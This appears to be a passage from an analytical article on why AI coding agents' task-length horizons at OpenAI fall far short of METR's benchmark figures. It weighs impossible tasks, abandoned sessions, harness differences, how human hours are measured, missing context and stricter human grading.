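Impossible tasks could therefore account for Naam's entire gap if they made up about 19% of the total. That share would be high, but the same arithmetic applies to every kind of failure that is equally common on short and long tasks, including successes misjudged as failures and sessions that users abandoned. Together these might plausibly reach 10% or 15%. OpenAI's classifier may also have labeled the outcomes of some impossible tasks as uncertain, which would reduce the effect of those tasks.

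Impossible tasks explain much less of the gap at 50% success. If 19% of tasks were impossible, that would reduce the 18-fold gap only to about tenfold. A constant share of impossible tasks also can't explain why the 80% horizon grew so slowly, because it would shorten that horizon by the same factor every month and leave its growth rate unchanged. A growing share could slow the growth, and so could harder delegated work.

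Users who stop a run early have a similar effect. According to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average. A researcher with that many agents may well abandon one session because another has found the answer, or because the experiment no longer seems worth doing. The abandoned agent might have succeeded if left alone, as it would be in a METR run. People are probably more likely to interrupt a long session than a short one. If so, early stopping would lower the 50% horizon more than the table suggests.

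### What the harness would have to do

OpenAI's researchers probably ran most of these sessions in Codex or an internal version of it. In September, OpenAI linked the growing number of experiments per researcher to wider use of Codex, although computing power had also grown. Researchers interviewed for the November report credited Codex with helping to generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

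The internal horizons were much shorter than the benchmark horizons. They should have been longer if production harnesses made agents much more capable than METR's scaffolds do. For the harness to explain the difference, Codex would have to make horizons about 33 times shorter than the harnesses behind the benchmark scores do. Given how steeply GPT-5's success rate falls as tasks get longer, switching to Codex would have to cut success from 50% to less than 6% on tasks of the same length.

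None of the differences in METR's comparisons is close to this large. The largest in favour of its own scaffold was nearly threefold. Even if the harness caused all of that difference and the effect still applied to newer models, a factor of about 11 would remain. The very large gaps on other benchmarks mostly came from missing tools or unreadable output, which a company whose researchers use its own product all day would probably notice and fix.

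Google's similar result also makes a fault in one harness less likely. Google's staff presumably use different tools and certainly use a different model, yet their agents' 80% horizon is within a few minutes of OpenAI's. The tasks and grading methods may also differ, so the agreement could be partly luck.

Token budgets are an equally unlikely explanation. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October at list prices, rising to $23,000 a day at the 90th percentile. Individual sessions may have had limits, but researchers were not restricted to the small budgets that stop agents early on many benchmarks.

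The harness may still have contributed to the improvement over the year. OpenAI listed changes to agent harnesses among the possible reasons for the rising value of token use, along with more activity, more expensive models and changes in how models behave. If Codex also became better at managing long sessions between March and October, that may explain some of the rise from 13% to 35% on the longest tasks. The published success rates depend on the model, the harness and the researchers' choice of tasks.

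OpenAI could separate these using its own records. It could take a random sample of failed sessions, restore the files to their starting state, and rerun the requests with the same model in several harnesses, including the original. If the other harnesses completed no more of the requests than the original did on its second try, the harness would have had little to do with the failures.

### Whose hours count

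Naam's comparison may use two different measures of human time. METR times newcomers to a project. If OpenAI assumed a researcher who already knew the code, it would record far fewer hours for the same work.

If the human times differ 5- to 18-fold, as they did between METR's contractors and its maintainers, a task that METR would put at 20 hours might appear in OpenAI's records as one to four hours. Correcting for this would shrink the factor of 33 to between 1.8 and 6.6. It would shrink the 18-fold gap at 50% success to between 1 and 3.6, so the difference in human times alone could explain most of that gap.

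The correction would be smaller if OpenAI's classifier assumed a worker less familiar with the work. The contractors' disadvantage on one codebase also may not apply to tasks such as monitoring a training run. Still, this explanation applies to both success rates and doesn't require a weakness in the model or the harness.

It also combines easily with the others. If OpenAI's human times are five times too short by METR's standard, a factor of 6.6 remains at 80% success. That remainder would be explained if about 16% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. No direct evidence supports the factor of five or the 16%, but neither is extreme.

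### Missing context and unclear requests

Context also affects whether the agent succeeds. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge that METR's self-contained tasks don't require. A researcher may ask an agent to repeat last week's experiment with the corrected data, without saying where the data is or what was wrong with it. A colleague would know both, but the agent has to search for this information and may find the wrong file.

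Project notes and access to internal documents can supply some of this, but not the parts nobody has written down. A better harness might therefore improve results at OpenAI even if a poor one didn't cause the gap.

Unclear requests cause a related problem. Researchers often work out what they want only after seeing a first result. When they then change the request, OpenAI may record an intervention even though the agent made no mistake. An agent that asks a sensible question before starting can also score worse than one that guesses correctly, because the reply may count as an intervention, and the task then no longer counts as a success without help.

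Requests for high-level judgement are a less likely cause than they may seem, because OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably by August. Most of this work is fairly close to the software and machine learning tasks in METR's suite. The agents also did well at troubleshooting internal infrastructure, and one team stopped holding office hours for researchers who needed help with their experiments.

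### Grading the whole piece of work

What counts as success also differs. METR's scoring programs can check only what their designers thought to test. In follow-up work, METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people grade the work as a whole. Code that passes its tests may still repeat existing functions, lack documentation or be too hard for anyone else to maintain.

Rejecting a fixed share of the work that passes its tests has the same effect on the horizon as including impossible tasks. If reviewers reject one passing result in four, an agent's success rate can never exceed 75%, so it has no 80% horizon, and its 50% horizon falls by a factor of 2.4. If long tasks give an agent more chances to produce something a reviewer dislikes, the share rejected will rise with task length and the 50% horizon will fall further.

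The way companies train models may contribute to the drop. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The method is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. A harness can include an instruction to tidy the code, but a model with little training in judging quality may fail to identify the parts a maintainer would object to.

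It is less certain that OpenAI's classifier was stricter than METR's scoring programs. Researchers complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop", which suggests they rejected some work that would have passed a test. But a researcher in a hurry may accept a script with a bug that one of METR's tests would have caught, and the classifier could record that session as a success. So stricter grading probably explains some of the gap for work that people review closely, but it may explain none of it for quick scripts they use once.

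When the same researchers were asked a hypothetical question about keeping access to frontier agents, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to do so, according to EconoTimes. An agent with an 80% horizon of 12 minutes can be worth that much because its users don't need to rely on it for hours at a time. They can reject a bad result, correct a promising one and start another attempt while they work on something else.
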